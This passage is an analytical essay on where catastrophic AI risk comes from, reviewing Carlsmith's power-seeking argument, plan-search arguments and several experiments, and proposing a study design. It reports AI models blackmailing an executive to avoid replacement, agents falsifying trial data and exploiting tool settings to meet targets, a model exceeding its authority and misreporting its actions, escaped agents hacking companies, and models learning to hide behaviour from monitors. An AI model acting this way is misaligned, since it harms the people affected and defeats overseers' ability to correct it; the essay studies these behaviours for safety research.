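The arithmetic has a simple repair, which is to estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Carlsmith does this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He breaks the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six claims:

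1. People will be able to build powerful AI systems that plan strategically.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power in very damaging ways.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

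He put the probability that all six claims are true at about 5 percent in April 2021 and above 10 percent a year later. He gave the feasibility claim 65 percent, so his original 5 percent implies about 8 percent for the other five together.

A measure aimed at one factor can also change another. A monitor that catches bad behaviour lowers *u*, and it may lower *c* too if the system expects to get caught. But if developers keep training the system until the monitor stops flagging it, they may teach it to hide bad behaviour, which raises *u* again. So a developer can't assume that dividing one factor by nine will divide the risk by nine.

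### Agency as the source

Carlsmith argues that the danger comes mainly from systems that seek power. A capable agent with the wrong goals might try to spread and to defeat the people trying to stop it, because power helps with almost any goal. The damage from a plane crash or nuclear meltdown is passive; contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it up. A system that doesn't seek power can still do a lot of harm, but only with the power it already has, and it won't resist being stopped. Carlsmith therefore finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct such a system before the harm became existential.

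Safeguards work less well against a system that is trying to get past them than against accidents. Suppose four independent safeguards each stop 90 percent of failures. An accident gets past all four once in 10,000 times. A system that keeps trying has a 63 percent chance of getting past them at least once in 10,000 attempts, and it may need far fewer attempts if it learns from each one. Agency can therefore raise *a* and *u* as well as *c*.

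But agency does little harm in a system that is weak or knows about only one thing. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo as a planner that pursues an objective, but it isn't dangerous, because it models only the Go board. Persistent harm can also occur without agency. Carlsmith mentions pathogens and computer viruses as a closer comparison to misaligned AI than contamination, because they copy themselves despite having no goals or intelligence. An AI system that copied itself in the same way could be very hard to remove.

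The argument that agency makes misalignment dangerous is strongest for the worst outcomes. Mindless copying can spread a problem, but a system needs something like planning to identify which official is about to shut it down.

### The search for powerful plans

Another view is that the danger comes from the task, so it remains even if the AI only gives advice. Raemon explains this view in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth.

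The argument starts with a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most plans that would work involve acquiring resources, because resources help with nearly everything. Most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan has to get many details right to respect them. Even with no wishes of its own, an AI that only answers questions, known as an *oracle*, would probably choose one of these bad plans if someone asked it for a plan that works.

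Raemon doubts that people screening the plans could recognise all the bad ones, and expects that they would have to read a great many before reaching a good one. Suppose a working plan must also get 20 yes-or-no details right to be good for people, and each is as likely to be wrong as right. Only about one working plan in a million (2<sup>20</sup>) would be good. At an hour per plan, a full-time reader would need about 500 years, on average, to find one. If the reader also mistakenly approves one bad plan in 1,000, about 1,000 bad plans will get through for every good one.

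That result depends heavily on the assumption that the AI picks evenly from all the plans that would work. A language model trained on human writing is more likely to suggest the kind of plan that a hospital or a drug company would write. If half of its plans are good, the same reader will approve about 1,000 good plans for every bad one. So the share of bad plans before review matters a lot, and nobody can work it out from the number of possible plans. Training that rewards a model only for results could raise that share. Raemon also worries that training an oracle to give reasonable-looking plans might produce plans that only look reasonable.

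A commenter explained why this problem doesn't arise in chess. People can describe all the legal moves and restrict the program's search to them, but nobody can list all the acceptable actions for curing cancer. On this view, breadth and skill are more dangerous than agency, and taking away a system's permission to act gives little protection.

Having people carry out an oracle's plan gives some protection, because they can stop when a step looks wrong and the oracle can't prevent them. How much this helps depends on whether the harm becomes visible before the last step.

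The commenters also disagreed about whether a helpful plan is harder to find than a destructive one. Ngo thought it was an open question whether solving alignment is harder than killing everyone. Another commenter expected killing everyone to be easier, since people can survive only within narrow ranges of temperature, pressure and atmosphere. If that's right, an AI able to solve alignment would already be able to find a plan to kill everyone, though it wouldn't necessarily propose one.

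### The combination as the source

Aguirre's answer is that the worst danger needs autonomy, generality and intelligence together. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* also names three properties, but not the same three:

- *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring great power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
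- *Agentic planning* means using a model of how the world works to choose plans that serve some objective, and then carrying them out.
- *Strategic awareness* means that this model is accurate enough to show what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

A strategically aware system could predict, roughly as accurately as a person, what would happen if it resisted a shutdown, and would use that prediction to plan. AlphaGo plans but lacks this awareness. A language model asked to complete a document that begins "the following is an excellent business plan" might have the awareness, but it isn't planning in Carlsmith's sense if it only produces likely text.

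A system can meet Carlsmith's conditions without being good at everything, though strategic awareness requires a broad understanding of the world. It also doesn't need permission to act, since a system that can only answer questions may still count as an agent. The planning can come from many systems that don't plan individually, so a collection of narrow services like Drexler's could meet the conditions as a whole. Aguirre would treat a highly capable, general but passive system more leniently than Carlsmith's definitions imply.

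Carlsmith describes his capability condition as closer to necessary than sufficient, and doubts that any threshold is both. A system that met all three conditions might still have good goals, or too little power to matter.

If all three properties are necessary, a developer could remove the danger by withholding one. Under the three-factor model, this is a good plan only if the developer can withhold nearly all of that property. With every factor at 0.9, cutting one to 0.1 still leaves a risk of 8.1 percent. Cutting all three to 0.1 brings the risk down to 0.1 percent. To achieve the same result by changing one factor alone, a developer would have to reduce it to about 0.0012.

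The properties may also be hard to separate. Aguirre notes that autonomy tends to go together with what he calls sovereignty, which means acting mainly on one's own goals and constraints. Carlsmith adds that developers may get agentic planning without wanting it. He compares them to table buyers, who will buy flammable tables if flammable wood is the cheapest material, even though they would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones.

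### Speed and scale as the source

People have recovered from many bad decisions because they had time to notice them, and a system that acts fast enough may not leave people that time.

Suppose a harmful plan takes 30 days at human speed, and each day people have a 10 percent chance of noticing and stopping it.

| Speed of the system | Time the plan takes | Chance that nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|
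| Human speed | 30 days | 4% |
| 10 times faster | 3 days | 73% |
| 100 times faster | About 7 hours | 97% |
| 1,000 times faster | About 43 minutes | 99.7% |

The first tenfold increase multiplies *u* by 17, and later ones hardly change it. So if the overseers work at human speed, a speed limit won't help much unless it keeps the system fairly close to human speed.

Aguirre's proposed cap of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second would have done that for o3, which used a lot of computation for each answer, but not for every system. He estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs only 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second to process text at human speed. Under the cap, an operator could run 10,000 to 100,000 copies of it at that speed.

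Scale creates a further problem when the copies are alike. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong on a given day. If the failures are independent, at least one copy goes wrong on 63 percent of days, and usually 999 others are available to report it. If the copies all fail for the same reason, they all go wrong together on one day in 1,000, and no working copy is left to report it. The average number of failures is the same in both cases.

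The best reply is that speed and scale make bad choices worse without causing them. A million fast copies of a harmless system would still be harmless. Speed can also help defenders, because an automatic safeguard doesn't have to wait for a person. Some dangers also develop slowly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how people might hand over decisions one at a time until they had no realistic way to take them back. They could have years to stop and still not do it, because each step looked convenient.

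### Testing whether models choose harm

Most experiments on misaligned behaviour measure *c*. Researchers put a model in a simulated situation where it could break a rule and count how often it does.

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in 2025, tested 16 models as email agents at a fictional company. Each model could read all the company's messages and send its own without approval. In the main test, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that day. The experiments varied whether the model faced replacement and whether its assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans.

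When both pressures were present, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 percent, GPT-4o in 15 percent and Llama 4 Maverick in none. Either pressure alone caused misbehaviour in some models, and the researchers saw no misbehaviour when both were absent.

To produce these figures, the researchers deliberately closed off the honest options so that harm would look like the only way for the model to protect its goal. They report that models preferred ethical means when they had them. The experiment therefore shows that a motive and an opportunity can be enough for a model to choose harm, but it provides little evidence about how often both will arise in ordinary work. The researchers kept the models' permissions the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how more or less autonomy would have changed the results. Comparing models doesn't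 isolate the effect of skill or breadth either, because the companies also trained them differently.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) used a less contrived kind of pressure, a performance target. Each of its 40 scenarios gives a model a role, rules, files and a target that it can miss honestly or meet by cheating. In one, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial is supposed to invite 50 eligible patients a day, but only 30 qualify. Another 25 have a laboratory result of 10.5, just above the limit of 10. One model claimed without evidence that these results were data-entry errors and overwrote all 25.

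Each scenario had two versions. One told the agent that it must reach the target, and the other only made clear that reaching it would be good. A panel of four AI models judged the runs. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 committed intentional violations in none of its 80 runs, GPT-5.5 in 21 percent and Grok 4.20 in 63 percent. Eleven of the models had bad runs, and when Li and colleagues asked them to judge those runs, seven recognised at least 82 percent of their own as unethical.

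The benchmark also compared a smaller and a larger model from each of two families:

| Family | Smaller model's violations | Larger model's violations | Runs where only the larger model broke the rules | Runs where only the smaller model did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 29% | 36% | 10 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6 (Alibaba) | 44% | 29% | 1 | 13 |

The larger gpt-oss model tended to fail because it investigated more. It read the source code of its tools and found settings it could exploit, where the smaller model just ran the tools and accepted the result. This is a plausible way for ability to raise *c*, since a system can't choose a loophole it hasn't found. But the evidence for it is weak. Fourteen tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 10 to 4 about 18 percent of the time. They split at least as unevenly as 13 to 1 only about 0.2 percent of the time, so the improvement in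 the Qwen family is much less likely to be chance. (Both percentages are somewhat too low, because the two versions of a scenario aren't independent tests.)

Newer models weren't reliably safer. Violations rose in four of nine product families and fell in five, and only the increases in Grok and GPT were clearly larger than chance would explain. The situation affected violations more than most of these upgrades did. Models preparing a paper for a journal manipulated data in 67 percent of runs, while the same models doing nearly the same analysis for a grant renewal did so in about 5 percent.

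Li and colleagues fixed the tools and allowed every agent at most 50 steps, so they didn't test autonomy or speed. A change in model size or generation also alters skill, breadth and training together. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that capability alone determines misbehaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 is a strong model and had the cleanest record, whereas the older Opus 4 had blackmailed in nearly every run of Anthropic's test. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but within Li and colleagues' benchmark, similarly capable models range from no violations to violations in most runs. Training seems to change *c* a lot without making the model weak.

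### Whether the errors serve a goal

A harmful act may be part of a plan or just a mistake, and the difference matters if agency is the source of danger. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure it. They ran models on the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose two archers always miss by five centimetres. The first always misses to the left, so all of the error is bias. The second misses equally often to the left and right, so all of it is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 for the first archer and 1 for the second.

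The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and models from the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, which could have explained this, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still less coherent. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones.

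Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems doing long tasks may cause something like industrial accidents, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, the long unaided runs that strategic tasks demand would bring more errors but less goal-directed behavior. Averaging several answers reduces the variance in the result, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

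*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* criticises Anthropic's measure because its technical sense of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one. For example, a model might behave perfectly in 95 percent of runs and carry out a carefully planned theft in the other 5 percent. If a theft counts as 1 and good behaviour as 0, the bias is 0.05 and its square is 0.0025. The variance is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. Variance therefore makes up 95 percent of the error, so the model counts as highly incoherent even though it planned every theft.

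*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment, which groups questions by how long the models reasoned about them, can't establish the hot mess paper's conclusion. The comparison within a single question partly answers that objection, but a model may also reason for longer because it is already confused.

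Hägele and colleagues also expect bias to dominate if developers train a capable model on a badly chosen goal. They didn't think their own tasks had this problem. The flawed training environments that Anthropic has blamed for some recent incidents did have it, so the findings are little reason to worry less about those incidents.

### When narrow training changes a broad model

The experiments above changed a model's situation or compared different models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues instead changed a model's training. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The examples contained nothing about politics, health or AI. Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of unrelated questions, saying for instance that AIs should rule over humans.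 The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

In a control group, the user in the examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class, and the same kind of training didn't produce the wider change. Both groups' examples contained flawed code, so the apparent intention behind it seems to have made the difference.

This result gives breadth an easily overlooked role in *c*. When the same model writes code, gives medical advice and assesses treaties, a fault introduced through one job can appear in the others. A system that could only write code could not have shown the fault in other kinds of work. The experiment measured only the model's answers, so it doesn't show that the model would have pursued any of these views over a long task, or that it could have avoided correction.

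### A model that OpenAI did not release

Evidence from real development is harder to interpret because companies change many things at once. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was supposed to carry out more complex tasks with less human help (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). In late September the company confirmed that it wouldn't release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and one of whether it reported its actions properly (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

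An agent that exceeds its authority chooses a course nobody approved, which raises *c*. If it also misreports its actions, it is harder to correct, which raises *u*. Both behaviors got worse in one model that OpenAI was also trying to make more capable. This kind of dependence makes multiplying averages misleading. But this is only one model, and OpenAI changed its skill, intended autonomy and training together, so nobody outside the company can tell which change was responsible.

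In this case people stopped the system before it reached any customers. The OpenAI agents that escaped in May got further and hacked other companies. They had all three factors to some degree, but not enough ability to cause a catastrophe.

### An experiment that would separate the properties

None of these studies varied breadth, autonomy and speed separately. Hägele and colleagues came closest to doing this for autonomy, since a longer run resembles a longer period of unsupervised work, but they compared runs that happened to differ in length.

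A better test would start with one model and give each property a low and a high setting. That makes eight combinations.

| Property | Low setting | High setting | What the researchers must keep equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | The model has unlearned every field except the one it needs | The full model | Skill at the assigned task |
| Autonomy | A reviewer approves each consequential step | Nobody approves anything | Tools and the number of steps allowed |
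| Speed | The model takes one step per simulated minute | It takes 100 steps per simulated minute | The total number of steps and how often overseers look |

Agency isn't in the table because researchers can't set it directly. They would have to measure it by counting how often the model tries something that nobody permitted. They should also record whether each attempt would have worked and whether the overseers caught it in time. These measurements would give separate estimates of *c*, *a* and *u* for every combination and show whether the factors rise together.

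Confounds are hard to keep out of these settings. Unlearning can damage skills that the researchers meant to preserve. A model that knows a reviewer is watching may behave better for that reason alone, so some runs should have a reviewer the model doesn't know about. The model may also realise that it is being tested. When Anthropic asked Claude to work out whether its situation was real before acting, Claude misbehaved more often in the runs where it said the situation was real.

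The experiment would need about 1,400 runs to detect a rise in violations from 10 to 15 percent, half at the low setting of a property and half at the high one. The same runs can serve for all three properties. Testing whether two properties together increase violations more than their separate effects would suggest would take about four times as many runs, roughly 5,500, if the extra increase is also five percentage points. That test matters most for Aguirre's answer, which depends on the combination. The researchers would learn very little from a model that never broke the rules at any setting, so they should choose one that sometimes does.

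Li and colleagues' benchmark would be a good starting point. Its full set of about 1,700 runs cost between $1,500 and $2,500, so 5,500 runs of similar length would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000. Making the narrow version of the model would probably cost more. The researchers would need many more than 40 scenarios, because repeating one scenario shows only how a model behaves in that scenario.
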